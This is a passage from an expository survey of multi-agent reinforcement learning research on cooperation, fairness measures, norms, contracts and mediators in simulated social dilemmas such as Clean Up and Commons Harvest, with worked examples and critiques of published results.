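Agents that train together may develop habits that work only within their own group. Melting Pot 2.0 tests for this by placing them with unfamiliar, pre-trained bots. It has 50-odd worlds, including three versions of Commons Harvest and a seven-player version of Clean Up, and over 250 test scenarios. Researchers can train agents in a world for as long as they like, but the agents meet the bots only in the test. In some scenarios the trained agents are in the majority, while in others they join a majority of bots with established habits. The score is the average return of the trained agents only.

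The behaviour that scores well varies by scenario. In one Clean Up scenario, three bots never clean, so the four trained agents must do all the cleaning and still get back to the orchard before the apples are gone. In another, four bots clean whatever happens, and the three trained agents score best if they only eat.

Another world, Allelopathic Harvest, comes closer to modelling a social convention. Sixteen players share a field of red, green and blue berries and can replant unripe ones in another colour. A berry ripens faster the more plants of its colour there are, so a field of one colour ripens three times as fast as an even mix. Eight players get a reward of 2 for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the remaining eight get 2 for green and 1 for any other. Everyone gains if the group settles on a colour, but the choice determines which half, if either, earns double.

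Agapiou and colleagues tested selfish and prosocial versions of three learning methods. In the prosocial versions, agents learned from the group's shared reward. The selfish versions scored higher on average, but in Clean Up only prosocial agents did significantly better than random ones. Prosocial agents also did best in two of the three versions of Commons Harvest. In several worlds, including a cooking game, every method scored close to random. In one cooking scenario the random agent scored highest because it kept out of the way of the competent bots. Agapiou and colleagues did not tune the methods carefully, and they present the results as a rough guide to what standard methods can do.

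The scores can be misleading. Agapiou and colleagues rescale them so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. In Coins, a two-player game in which taking the other player's coins hurts that player, random behaviour scores so low that all the trained agents look good by comparison, even though none had learned to cooperate. The average score also doesn't show how rewards are divided among players. In the version of Commons Harvest with defensible rooms, agents could take turns harvesting and obtain just as much in total with less inequality. Agapiou and colleagues have never seen agents learn this, and they acknowledge that doing so would not raise the score.

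### A contest won with hand-written rules

In 2023 Melting Pot became the basis of a public contest. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* lists building "consensus on metrics for cooperation" among its aims. Twenty-three teams took part, and the organisers tested the final entries in four worlds, on 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen.

The winning team hard-coded its agents' behaviour for each world. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, the team's agents in Clean Up first line up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners, and the others at the wall only harvest. A cleaner leaves for the orchard if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps or has seen enough other players in the water. This sensible division of labour resembles Ostrom's position rules, with two roles and a procedure for filling them. But people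 devised it, so its success provides little evidence about whether agents can learn such an arrangement.

In a world where the task is to claim territory, the same team's agents open with a fixed sequence of moves that serves as a password. They treat a neighbour who does not perform it as a stranger and try to manoeuvre strangers into firing range. The agents coordinate effectively within their group, at the expense of everyone outside it.

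In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the contest. They labelled each scenario by the kinds of cooperation it requires and used the scores to estimate how well each entry met those requirements. The top entries were more likely to score highly where no cooperation was needed, and some lower-scoring entries had stronger cooperative abilities. These estimates depend on the labels, which Tešić and colleagues think need refinement. Still, the finding fits the scoring rule, since an agent visiting a group that always cleans scores best by free-riding.

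A Melting Pot score measures how well agents do for themselves among unfamiliar partners, which sometimes requires cooperation. Agapiou and colleagues suggested also looking at the bots' average return and how equally it is distributed, to see whether the agents being tested harm the bots. A fairness study would need at least these two measures. The later contest in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) also tests language-model agents with unfamiliar partners.

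### SocialJax and the price of cooperation

Melting Pot is slow to train on without a large number of processors. SocialJax rebuilds nine environments, mostly from Melting Pot, to run on graphics processors. Guo and colleagues report that this makes training at least 50 times faster. For Coins, a billion steps took under three hours, compared with about 150 or 1,300 hours for Melting Pot, depending on the training software. The speedup comes from running thousands of copies of an environment at once, but a single copy of Clean Up is slower than the original.

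The speed made it practical for Guo and colleagues to systematically vary how much weight each agent gives to the others' rewards. With a ratio of 0.5, an apple that another agent eats counts half as much to an agent as one it eats itself. The table shows the average return in four of the environments.

| Environment | Own reward only | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.75 | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
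| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Coop Mining, where agents can dig iron alone or gold together, agents need only a little concern for others to do well. In Gift Refinement, where tokens become more valuable when agents give them away, they need fully shared rewards. In Clean Up, an intermediate level of reward sharing gave the best result, but returns varied so much between training runs that its advantage over a level of 0.75 is uncertain. Guo and colleagues suspect that fully shared rewards make it harder to tell which agent earned a reward and let some agents free-ride.

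They also measured cooperation directly, with a different count for each environment. In Clean Up, they counted cleaned river cells. Selfish agents cleaned about 9, agents with a fully shared reward 110, and agents with the best ratio 107. Agents with the best ratio earned nearly twice as much as those with a fully shared reward, so the extra reward must have come from something other than more cleaning. Agents trained with MAPPO, a method that draws on all agents' observations during training, cleaned the most, at 134. Those trained with VDN, which also trains agents for the team's total, cleaned only 14.

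A higher score on this kind of count is not always a better outcome. In Commons Harvest, the measure is the number of apples left on the map. Agents trained to be as altruistic as possible left 38 apples in the open field, compared with 24 under a fully shared reward, but their return was only 255, compared with 420. They were leaving apples for others that nobody ate. Seeing this requires both the count and the return, since either alone would be misleading.

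### Rules that the programmer has turned into physics

The environment fixes how apples grow in these worlds, as it should, but it also fixes many things that a village would have to settle by rules. Perolat and colleagues' beam removes its target for 25 steps. In Melting Pot's Clean Up, the removal lasts 50 steps, while Hughes and colleagues' beam subtracts 50 from the target's reward and 1 from the user's. The agents can't change these penalties. They also have no procedure for deciding what counts as an offence or who may punish it, and any agent can fire at any other for any reason. Whoever eats an apple keeps the reward, so what agents have gathered needs no protection.

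The agents decide whether to clean, whom to shoot, where to stand and which colour to plant. An observer may find a norm in those choices if, for example, most of the group shoots anyone who takes the last apple of a patch. But agents who shoot to remove competitors, as Perolat and colleagues' agents did, can produce a similar pattern of shooting. The worlds therefore represent the problem that institutions address, and some crude tools for dealing with it, much better than they represent the institutions.

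Most of the cooperation in these experiments came from changing the reward function. Hughes and colleagues object to having agents maximise the group's total reward because this assumes away the question of how individuals come to act for others. The partial sharing in SocialJax can be read more charitably, as a levy in which each agent gives up part of every reward and the program divides it equally among the others. In a village of ten households, a ratio of 0.5 would mean handing over about 82% of every catch. Real villages would have to agree on such a levy and collect it from people who might hide their fish, whereas SocialJax applies it automatically and no agent can evade it. Experiments with added sanctions and contracts leave more of the agreeing and enforcing to the agents, and in GovSim, a simulated fishery for language-model agents, they can also discuss how much to catch.

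## How fairness is measured in a simulated society

If four households catch 16 crates of fish between them, each may have taken four, or one may have taken all 16. Researchers who care about how the catch is divided report a measure of fairness alongside the total harvest. Several such measures exist, and the same change can increase fairness by one measure and reduce it by another.

### Measures for individuals and for groups

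Let *xᵢ* be the total reward of person *i* over an episode, and *n* the number of people. Four common measures need nothing else:

- Total welfare is Σ*xᵢ*. It ignores who gets what.
- The Gini index is ΣΣ|*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| ÷ (2*n*Σ*xᵢ*), where the double sum runs over all ordered pairs of people. It is 0 when everyone gets the same and (*n* − 1)/*n* when one person gets everything.
- The worst-off person's return is the smallest *xᵢ*.
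- Proportional fairness is Σ ln *xᵢ*. A small gain counts three times as much for someone with 2 crates as for someone with 6.

Measures of group fairness usually start from a rate, such as loans approved divided by applications received. With two groups, the measure is the absolute difference between their rates. For more than two, Lazri and colleagues use the standard deviation of the rates:

√(Σ(*rₖ* − *r̄*)² ÷ *D*)

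Here *rₖ* is the rate of group *k*, *r̄* is the average of the rates, and *D* is the number of groups. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) instead subtracts the lowest rate from the highest.

Suppose three regions insure 90% of their residents and a fourth insures 50%. The standard deviation is about 17 percentage points. With nine regions at 90% and one at 50%, it falls to 12 points, although people in the lowest region are no better off. The difference between the highest and lowest regions is 40 points in both cases, but it doesn't take into account any region in between.

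Individual and group measures can also give opposite results. Suppose two fishers from family A land 6 and 2 crates, and two from family B also land 6 and 2. After a change in the rules, the fishers in family A land 5 each and those in family B land 3 each. The catches are now more equal between individuals but less equal between families, whose totals have gone from 8 each to 10 and 6.

| Measure | 6, 2, 6, 2 | 5, 5, 3, 3 |
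|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 16 | 16 |
| Gini index | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Worst-off person's return | 2 | 3 |
| Sum of logarithms | 4.97 | 5.42 |
| Gap between family averages | 0 | 2 |

The total is unchanged and the other three individual measures improve, yet both members of family A now land more than either member of family B. If the fishers had come from families A, B, A and B in that order, the same catches would have moved the gap from 4 to 0, and no other row would have changed. Individual measures do not depend on which family each fisher belongs to, so they cannot show that a rule favours a family.

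Three of the individual measures lie on a single scale. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to maximise a sum of *U*(*xᵢ*), with

*U*(*x*) = *x*¹⁻ᵅ ÷ (1 − *α*), or ln *x* when *α* = 1

Here *α* sets how quickly a small gain loses value as a person gets richer, and is unrelated to the learning rate in Q-learning. At *α* = 0 the sum is total welfare, at *α* = 1 it is proportional fairness, and for very large *α* only the worst-off person matters. If two people could receive either 9 and 1 crates or 4 crates each, *α* = 0 favours the unequal split because its total is higher (10 against 8), while *α* = 1 favours the equal split because its product is higher (16 against 9). The measure ignores group membership at every value of *α*.

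Fairness measures that take the logarithm of returns require those returns to be positive, so they work poorly in games where agents can fine each other. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues add a small constant to each return and assume that rewards are never negative.

### Averaging by period or overall

Simulated institutions make decisions over many periods, and an overall rate depends on whether one averages the rates from each period or pools all the decisions first. Suppose a bank approves 10 of 10 applicants from a group in one period and 0 of 90 in the next. The average of the two rates is 50%, but the bank has approved only 10% of the group's applicants.

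Xu, Deng and colleagues show that this choice can hide a large bias. In their example, a bank rejects all applicants in the first period, when one is blue and 100 are red. It approves all applicants in the second, when 100 are blue and one is red. The two groups have equal approval rates within each period, so adding up the differences period by period gives a bias of zero. Across both periods, however, the bank has approved 100 of 101 blue applicants and 1 of 101 red ones.

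The period-by-period measure also gives the bank an incentive to approve red applicants when few of them apply. If the single approval for the red group had gone to one of the 100 applicants in the busy period, the measured bias would have been above zero, even though the bank would have approved just as many people. Xu, Deng and colleagues call this temporal discrimination, and they avoid it by dividing a group's total approvals by its total applications. However, their formal definition discounts later periods, so timing still matters unless there is no discounting.

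Overall approval rates can also hide unequal treatment within individual years. If a bank rejects all of group A and approves all of group B in one year, then does the reverse in the next, both groups can end up with an overall rate of 50%. It seems sensible to keep the counts and calculate both yearly and overall rates. Lazri and colleagues' simulators allow this because they return the numbers of approvals and applicants at each step, and researchers calculate the rates themselves.

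A similar problem affects individual measures. If two agents take turns, with a different one collecting all ten apples in each episode, the Gini index is 0.5 in every episode but 0 for their average returns. The objective of Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues uses expected returns, so this kind of arrangement counts as fair under it.

### The Fair-Efficient Network

*Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang and Lu, 2019) was an early attempt to train agents to share. It measures fairness by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the agents' rewards divided by their mean. For a fixed number of agents, this measure ranks outcomes by fairness in the same order as Jain's index.

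Each agent in their Fair-Efficient Network learns from a modified reward:

(*ū* ÷ *c*) ÷ (*ε* + |*uᵢ* ÷ *ū* − 1|)

Here *uᵢ* is the agent's average reward per step so far, *ū* is the average across agents, *c* is the largest reward available in one step and *ε* is 0.1. An agent's reward rises with *ū* and falls as *uᵢ* moves away from *ū* in either direction. If *ū* ÷ *c* is 0.25, an agent exactly at the average receives a reward of 2.5, and an agent 50% above or below it receives about 0.42.

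Jiang and Lu found that a single policy had trouble pursuing both aims. They gave each agent a controller that switches between several policies, one of which seeks only the ordinary reward. The controller learned to use this selfish policy mostly when its agent had fallen behind.

In the scheduling task, four agents on a five-by-five grid compete for one cell, and the agent occupying it earns a reward of 1 per step. The table shows averages over five training runs.

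| Training goal | Time the cell is occupied | Coefficient of variation | Worst-off agent's reward per step | Best-off agent's reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 96% | 1.57 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Average reward | 84% | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Worst-off agent's reward | 47% | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Modified reward, single policy | 57% | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Fair-Efficient Network | 90% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

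Agents trained to raise the worst-off agent's reward left that agent with 0.07, less than half of what it got under the Fair-Efficient Network. Jiang and Lu explain that this goal depends on all the agents at once, which makes it hard for any one of them to improve. A good measure of fairness can therefore be a poor training signal. The coefficient of variation also needs to be read alongside another measure, because the single-policy version comes close to the full network on equality but leaves the cell empty 43% of the time.

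In another task, ten Pac-Man figures of different sizes and speeds chase ghosts, and a figure grows larger and faster with each ghost it eats. Selfish learners ate about 791 ghosts in total. The most successful figure ate roughly 200 and the least successful ate one. With the Fair-Efficient Network, the total was about 830 and every figure ate between 79 and 94. The totals varied enough between runs that the extra 39 ghosts may be due to chance, but the gain in equality is far too large to be explained that way.

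The network's advantage was greatest in a simulated factory, where it made 48 products and selfish learners made 19. Each product needs one part from each of five agents, so the slowest agent limits the output and any surplus parts go to waste. Equality and efficiency coincide in this task because of how Jiang and Lu designed it.

### Proportional fairness in Clean Up

Later experiments moved to social dilemmas. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, trained seven agents in Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody cleans the river. Each agent maximised

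ln *Vᵢ* + *w* × (sum of ln *Vⱼ* over the other agents)

where *V* is an agent's expected return and *w* is its degree of altruism. At *w* = 1, all the agents pursue proportional fairness for the group.

By the end of training, these agents were collecting about 120 apples per episode, in similar shares. Agents trained to maximise the plain total levelled off near 40 apples per episode. Only two of them harvested, while the rest cleaned or did nothing, and the Gini index was close to 0.8, where the maximum for seven agents is 0.86.

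Oddly, agents that pursued the total reward ended up with a third of it. Xu, Braud and colleagues attribute this to the usual difficulty of telling which agent earned a shared reward. Proportional fairness divides each agent's contribution to the learning signal by its expected return, so the successful harvesters no longer dominate that signal. If this explanation is right, the gain came from easier learning as much as from fairness.

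The comparison may also have put the plain total at a disadvantage. Training lasted only 300,000 steps, and Xu, Braud and colleagues propose repeating the comparison with stronger learning algorithms. The follow-up by Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues did so, using methods that update the agents one after another so that each can account for the earlier changes. The fair versions then had only a minimal advantage in total apples in Clean Up. They still tended to produce a lower Gini index, and more so as *α* rose. The evidence that proportional fairness reduces inequality is therefore better than the evidence that it triples the harvest. Neither paper's learning curves show how much the results vary between independent training runs, and this variation can be large in Clean Up.

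More concern for others was not always better. In the earlier experiment, *w* = 0.7 gave the largest harvest. At *w* = 0.2, agents coordinated too little on cleaning, and full altruism produced the fewest apples and the least equality. Guo and colleagues also found that partial reward sharing in Clean Up worked best at an intermediate level. In the follow-up, raising *α* above 1 made training unstable because the learning signal then came almost entirely from the worst-off agents. If those agents failed to explore, the whole group suffered.

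The agents in these experiments also faced no hard choices about how to divide the apples. Xu, Braud and colleagues note that the apples grew back so quickly that seven agents put little pressure on the supply. They recommend testing more agents with slower regrowth, so that there are not enough apples for everyone.

### When equal rewards are the wrong target

The agents in Clean Up have the same abilities and get the same reward for an apple. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) changed this in *Fairness over Equality* and found that some established methods began to encourage the behaviour they were meant to prevent.

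One of these methods is inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues introduced to grid worlds. It adjusts an agent's reward as follows:

adjusted reward = own reward − *a* × (average amount by which others are ahead) − *b* × (average amount by which the agent is ahead)

The comparison uses recent rewards and gives older ones gradually less weight. Suppose two agents each eat one apple, which is worth 0.5 to one and 1.5 to the other. With *a* = 5 and *b* = 0.05, the values Jiang and Lu used for this method, the adjusted rewards are −4.5 and 1.45, so one agent receives a heavy penalty even though both behaved identically.

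Demir and colleagues put five low-reward and five high-reward agents into Harvest, a game in which overharvesting can use up all the apples. Under inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. Social value orientation, another method, penalises an agent when the ratio between its own reward and the others' differs from a target. Under this method, both kinds of agent fired their beams equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues infer that the low-reward agents were aiming at the high-reward agents, since removing them narrows the reward gap.

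Their remedy is to judge each agent's outcome against the outcomes possible for that agent. They illustrate it with two prisoners, one of whom gets five extra years in every case because of an earlier conviction. If that prisoner betrays a loyal partner, the traitor serves five years and the partner three. Comparing the raw sentences makes the traitor look like the victim. On a scale from each prisoner's own worst outcome (0) to their own best (1), the traitor scores 1 and the partner 0.

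In the simulations, the scale runs from the lowest to the highest recent reward the agent has had so far in the episode. Demir and colleagues also gave agents with more influence on the environment a stronger social motive, and replaced global knowledge of rewards with information from nearby agents. With these changes, the low-reward agents in Harvest started collecting again and the targeted firing stopped. In Coins, both agents learned to take only their own coins.

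Rescaling each agent's rewards by its own maximum works well for recognising cooperation, but it would be a risky way to measure justice. If buyers pay one family half price for its fish, that family's best possible day is worth half as much, so it can still score 1 on its own scale. The rescaling removes the disadvantage that a study of discrimination would look for. An agent that has always received low rewards also has a low maximum, which makes its poor results look better. Whether to rescale depends on why the agents differ, and the rewards alone do not show that.

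### Why discrimination needs groups

If ten boats are identical and have no family names, a researcher could still label five of them A and five B and calculate a gap between the groups, which might be large in any one run. But nothing in the environment responds to these labels, so the gap would be due to luck, and over many runs each group would come out ahead about equally often unless a coding error, such as a fixed order of moves, favoured one of them. Discrimination can occur only if agents have a trait that others can observe and some decision depends on it.

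Lazri and colleagues object that Jiang and Lu's environments compare individual agents and contain no wider population divided into groups. They also call those agents homogeneous, which is not quite accurate, since the factory agents need different materials and the Pac-Man figures start out unequal. The main objection holds, because no agent in these tasks decides how to treat another based on its group.

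*Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which six players, each purple or teal, cross a river in two-seat boats to reach apples. A player can paddle, which is efficient if the partner paddles too, or flail, which barely moves the boat and gives a paddling partner a penalty of 0.5. Players can see each other's colour before choosing partners. Each player also wears a unique badge, so others can learn who rows well by watching and remembering.

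When colour correlated with rowing style in the training population, the agents learned to choose partners largely by colour. This is statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by an easily visible trait because that trait has predicted something useful in the past. The discrimination was weaker when the training population was less biased and when the agents had a form of memory, but every algorithm tested still showed substantial bias.

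In their mathematical model, an agent can lose much of its potential reward by always choosing partners by colour. Suppose a good partner yields 3 per race, a bad one yields 0, and half of the players of the preferred colour are good. Over eight races, an agent that always chooses by colour earns 12 on average. An agent that chooses by colour only in the first race, watches how everyone rows, and then picks good partners earns 22.5 on average. The experiment runs in a small grid world, so researchers can study at least one kind of discrimination without simulating an institution. They still need a group measure to detect it, such as the difference in how often purple and teal players are chosen.

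For other questions, individual measures are enough. If four computing jobs share a processor, the designer mainly needs to know whether any job never gets a turn, and the worst-off job's share shows this. Individual measures also don't require anyone to decide beforehand which groups matter. They can reveal a neglected household in any family, whereas 6, 2, 6, 2 got a perfect score when only the gap between families was measured.

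### Fair outcomes and fair procedures

Every measure so far is based on what people received, so a village vote and a chief's order that lead to the same catches get the same result. But people also care how a decision is made. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) retells the case of a woman who left court angry because the judge had dismissed her traffic ticket without hearing her argument.

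Caiata and colleagues propose measuring how much influence each agent has. In their setting, a group repeatedly picks one option, and each option gives every agent some reward. Suppose two of three agents want option 1, the third wants option 2, and each agent gets 1 when the group picks its favourite and 0 otherwise. Always choosing option 1 gives the highest total reward, while choosing each option half the time gives the most equal rewards. With equal influence, each agent assigns a third of the probability to its favourite, so the group chooses option 1 two-thirds of the time.

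Maximising the sum of logarithms happens to give the same two-thirds here, but equal outcomes do not always mean equal influence. Caiata and colleagues describe two children who both rank the car seats, from best to worst, as front, back right and back left. One always sits at the back right, while the other alternates between the front and the back left. If the back right is worth half as much as the front and the back left is worth nothing, both children do equally well on average, but only one gets to sit in the front.

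Even this measure captures only part of the procedure. It compares the final probabilities with people's preferences, so a dictator who guessed those preferences and chose option 1 two-thirds of the time would get a perfect score without asking anyone. It also leaves out whether the woman in court got to speak. To study that, researchers need an environment with actions such as voting, objecting and appealing, and a record of who had the chance to use them. They could then compute the ordinary gap in rates for hearings as well as for loans.

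## Norms, punishment, contracts and mediators

Several research groups have added norms, contracts and officials to social-dilemma worlds such as Clean Up and Commons Harvest, usually one at a time.

### Learning from public punishments

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave agents a public record of punishments. Whenever one agent has another within range of its punishment beam, the record shows what that agent saw and whether it fired. They compare this to gossip, through which a whole community soon learns who has offended.

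Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish the behaviour the agent is looking at. The agent gets a small bonus for firing when its classifier predicts punishment, and a penalty twice as large for firing when it doesn't. Nobody tells the agents which behaviour is wrong. If early, almost random firing happens to punish one kind of behaviour more often, the agents learn to punish it, and the pattern strengthens.

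One test used Allelopathic Harvest, the berry-planting world where sixteen agents do best by settling on one colour. The other used a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution, in which apples grow only if the group concentrates on removing one kind. Agents take on the colour of whatever they last planted or cleaned and turn grey after eating, so likely free-riders are easy to spot. An agent that is hit freezes for 25 steps. If it is hit again soon afterwards, it loses 10 points and is removed for 25 steps.

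Groups with the classifier coordinated better than ordinary learners and earned more, even after penalties. The number of beam hits was about the same in the berry world and higher in Clean Up, so the gain must have come from how agents used the beam.

Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. Vinitsky and colleagues report total reward and the share of the leading colour, but neither measures the inequality that arises when a group settles on red or green.

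The norms also depended on the researchers stopping the classifiers' training after 50 million steps. When training continued, the group's reward rose quickly and then fell. One possible reason is that once agents stop committing an offence, the classifier gets no new examples of it and stops recognising it, so the offence returns. The guard in the fishing village could cause a similar relapse by staying ashore once everyone obeys. In another variant, each agent learned only from punishments it had experienced itself. Groups of these agents did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as groups with the public record.

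### A pointless taboo

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, supplied the rule themselves and studied whether agents would learn to enforce it. Eight agents gather berries that come in 24 colours and are worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats it, every berry becomes worth only 1 point to that agent. By then the agent has usually eaten many other berries, so it is hard to learn which one was poisonous.

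A taboo can make this easier, because punishment comes sooner than the poison's effects. An agent that eats the forbidden berry is marked by a change of colour that the other agents can see. An agent that hits another with its beam loses 20 points, and the target loses 35. If the target is marked, the shooter also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15. A hit therefore raises the shooter's score on average only if the chance that the target is marked is above 20/35, or about 57%.

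Köster and colleagues compared populations with no taboo, with a taboo on a poisonous berry, and with an additional taboo on a harmless one. Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. With a taboo, they first stopped shooting agents that had not broken it, then became good at catching offenders, and finally began to avoid the forbidden berry.

The pointless taboo helped with this last step. Agents with both taboos had two forbidden berries to avoid instead of one, yet late in training they ate fewer forbidden berries in total. Köster and colleagues suggest that more offences early on give agents more practice at punishing. Some populations with only the useful taboo started shooting innocent agents again, which did not happen in populations with both taboos.

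The benefit to total reward was temporary. When Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods, it was clear only in the third and fourth. In this environment, the group loses 20 points with each correct punishment and 55 with each mistaken one. The extra taboo tended to help more when there were more berry colours or the poison acted more slowly, though not consistently. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, a later paper on the same idea, also attributes the benefit to practice in enforcing and obeying norms generally. These results are fairly good evidence about how agents learn a rule, but they don't explain why real societies keep pointless rules for centuries.

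### Contracts and side payments

The agents in these environments never agreed to the norms that others enforce against them. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) instead lets one agent propose a contract, which takes effect only if all the others accept. The contract transfers reward between agents according to what they do, without forbidding any action, and the transfers always sum to zero.

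In the five-agent contribution game described earlier, an agent always gains 0.6 by not paying into the common project. Suppose a contract makes every non-payer hand over an amount *θ*, which the program divides equally among the other four. The gain from not paying is now 0.6 − *θ*, so any *θ* above 0.6 removes it. With *θ* = 0.7, the payoffs are:

| Other agents who pay | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
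| Payoff for paying | 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.55 | 0.775 | 1.0 |
| Payoff for not paying | 0 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.9 |

Paying now earns an agent 0.1 more than not paying, whatever the others do. If everyone pays, no money changes hands under the contract and each agent earns 1. Without the contract each would earn 0, so selfish agents have good reason to accept it.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If every agent sees the full state and contracts can be detailed enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximizes total reward. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent would gain by deviating at any point in the game.

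Their proof also shows that the proposer can keep the entire gain. In the contribution game, the proposer could charge each of the other four agents a signing fee of 1, leaving them with 0, the same as without a contract, and itself with 5. Total reward would be at its maximum, but the Gini index would be 0.8, the highest possible for five agents. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting transfers to make outcomes fairer, though this may reduce total reward. The guarantee also fails if several agents can propose contracts, because an agent may use its own contract to strengthen its bargaining position for the next.

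In the experiments, groups of two, four or eight agents negotiated a single number in a contract that the researchers had designed. In Clean Up it was a payment of up to 0.2 for each piece of waste removed, and in Harvest a fine of up to 10 for eating an apple with few other apples nearby. A standard learning algorithm worked in simple games but struggled in Clean Up with four or eight agents, probably because proposers had to choose contracts before anyone had learned how to behave under them. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore had agents practise under random contracts before learning to propose and accept contracts. In the grid worlds, total reward then matched or exceeded that of a single program controlling all the agents, except in Harvest with two agents, who had so much space that they hardly got in each other's way.

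Other contracts prescribe actions instead of transferring reward. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020), a contract becomes binding when two players offer identical terms, and the environment then blocks any action that would break it. In one three-player game, two agents who could sign contracts learned to eliminate a third who could not, so contracts can also help signatories harm outsiders. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) favours transfers because specifying the required actions for every possible situation is laborious and such terms can be harder to enforce.

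### Mediators

*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a mediator that acts for every agent that delegates to it. Agents may choose not to delegate, but those that do cannot then act for themselves.

In the contribution game, a mediator could contribute for all five agents if they all delegate to it, and for none of them otherwise. If four agents delegate, the fifth gets 1 by joining them and 0 by staying out, so all five have a reason to join. But if one agent stays out anyway, the other four also get 0, although they could have earned 0.6 each by contributing without that agent.

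McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, object that this kind of punishment tends to leave everyone worse off. Their mediator tries to improve results for the agents that delegate without making any of them worse off. It greatly increased total welfare in their tests, which included a social dilemma with learning agents. When it had a mistaken model of what agents wanted, results fell only to the level reached without a mediator. In the contribution game, however, a mediator with this aim could contribute on behalf of the four remaining agents, and the one that stayed out would collect 1.6 and have no reason to join.

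Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025), in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the mediator a smaller role, which is to choose the agent that leads at each stage. The mediator aims to maximise the worst-off agent's return. In their version of the game Chicken, if the leader drives straight ahead, it gets 7 and the follower gets 2. If the leader brakes, both get 6. Over four rounds, a selfish agent that always led would earn 28 and its follower 8. Each agent would earn 18 if two selfish agents took turns leading, or 24 if the leader always braked.

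The mediator encourages braking by keeping track of past rewards, so that it can let an agent that acted fairly lead again. This incentive disappears in the last round, when there is no later turn to lead, so the mediator also threatens to move reward between agents at the end. With both incentives, the worst-off agent did as well as possible in Chicken and nearly as well as possible in a Prisoner's Dilemma, with two players and with four. Fixed, alternating and elected leaders all did worse. The mediator also did best in a grid world where every leader could choose between a resource worth 5 to itself and 1 to a follower, and one worth 4 to each.

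The poor performance of elected leaders is weak evidence about real elections, because Dodwadmath and Maghsudi gave the mediator a fair goal and the voters selfish ones. Followers also respond to the leader by a fixed rule, and leading is always an advantage. The researchers leave other cases, such as games where following is better, to future work.

### Agents that favour the worst-off

Researchers can also build the fairness goal into every agent. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) uses the maximin principle associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which is to make the worst-off person as well off as possible. Four agents gather berries, which they can eat or throw to one another. An agent gives itself a bonus of 0.4 if its action raises the lowest well-being in the group, and a penalty of 0.4 if it passes up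 a chance to do so. Woodgate and colleagues compare the bonus to happiness and the penalty to guilt.

In the allotment scenario, each agent may pick berries only on its own plot, and some plots yield more than others. An agent's well-being is the number of steps it could survive on its health and stored berries. The table shows averages over 2,000 episodes.

| Measure | Ordinary agents | Rawlsian agents |
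|---|---|---|
| Gini index of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Length of episode, out of 50 steps | 47.36 | 48.19 |

Inequality fell by half, which is a large effect, but the worst-fed agent did not eat significantly more. Survival rose by less than one step, which Woodgate and colleagues classify as negligible. The survival figures are also puzzling. Some episodes ended early because every agent had died, but under the published settings an agent starts with 5 units of health and loses 0.01 per step, so it could not starve within 50 steps.

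It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the Rawlsian rule. To compensate for the maximin bonus, Woodgate and colleagues reduced the Rawlsian agents' reward for eating a berry from 1 to 0.8 but left the reward for throwing one at 0.5. That change alone made throwing more attractive relative to eating.

The program records a behaviour as a norm when at least 90% of agents share it, which in a group of four means all of them. In one such norm, healthy agents with a moderate stock of berries throw some to neighbours who are badly off. But no agent punishes another for keeping its berries, so this is closer to a shared habit than to a rule in Ostrom's sense. The agents also cannot challenge the division into unequal plots, which causes much of the inequality.

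### Regulation by predicted reward

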